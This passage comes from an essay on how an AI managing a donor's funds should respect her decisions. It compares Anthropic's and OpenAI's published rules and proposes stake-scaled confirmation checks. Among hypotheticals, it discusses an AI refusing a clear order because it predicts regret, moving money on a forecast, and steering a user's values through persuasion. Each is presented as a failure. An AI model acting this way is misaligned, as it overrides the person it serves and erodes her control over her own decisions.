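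Demanding all seven checks every time would be a mistake. If each one independently stopped one sincere order in ten, together they would stop about 52 percent of sincere orders (1 − 0.9^7). Kanwal and Tran think the requirements on an AI should grow with its influence, and it seems equally reasonable for them to grow with the stakes. For one month's purchases, the AI might just ask Maya whether she is sure. If she wants to give away the whole endowment, it should ask for most of the checks.

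The checks should apply in both directions. If Maya is about to give up pianos and the AI talks her out of it, it has influenced her just as much, and her renewed order for pianos needs the same scrutiny. An AI that checked only new values would in effect be serving the original Maya. If a check fails, an order she has withdrawn remains withdrawn. The AI then has a reason to ask her again and perhaps to hold the money, but not to buy another piano.

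### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on how their models should treat what people want. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that the company uses the document in training and that its content directly shapes Claude's behavior. In the document, Askell and colleagues tell Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They call manipulation and flattery corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing disrespectful.

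By these standards, Claude should not attach a paragraph about dying children to every piano invoice. If it expects Maya to regret her order for nets, it may tell her so, but it should not refuse the order for that reason.

Askell and colleagues use idealization in one place, where they accept a user's reliance on Claude if she would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. That test is harder to apply to values. If Maya gradually lets Claude decide what her foundation should care about, she may come to endorse the arrangement partly because Claude has shaped her standards. Askell and colleagues add that the case is different if a person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, which gives her earlier wishes some weight.

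OpenAI lists human agency among the five values in its October 2026 Model Spec. Newsroom America reports that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Under the new text, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. If the user is about to send an angry email that she might regret, the model can point this out and help her reflect. But it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

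For Maya, this means the AI must not move the money based on a forecast, or refuse her order for nets because it predicts she will go back to pianos. Mowshowitz also reports that the model should use a person's history to adjust its answers without overriding the details of a request. So the AI's years of memories about pianos shouldn't outweigh a clear new order for nets.

Both companies want their models to help people think and then leave the decision to them. But according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic puts more emphasis on character. OpenAI's rule about predictions has the advantage of being fairly easy for an outsider to check, since the AI has broken it if the money moved before Maya gave an order.

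It is much harder to check whether an AI helped someone reflect or steered her. An AI that may bring up considerations "when appropriate" still has to choose which ones, and Maya's instruction may depend on that choice. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An example in which the model's argument led the user to give the instruction would be more useful.

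Other parts of a model's training can also work against its written rules. Both companies tell their models to respect a person's decisions, but if Carroll and colleagues are right, training on human ratings resembles final reward, which favors whatever leaves people satisfied afterward. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. A developer could test whether Maya's AI follows its written rules by giving it users with a range of settled values and recording how often it starts an argument, which side it takes, and whether it stops when they ask.
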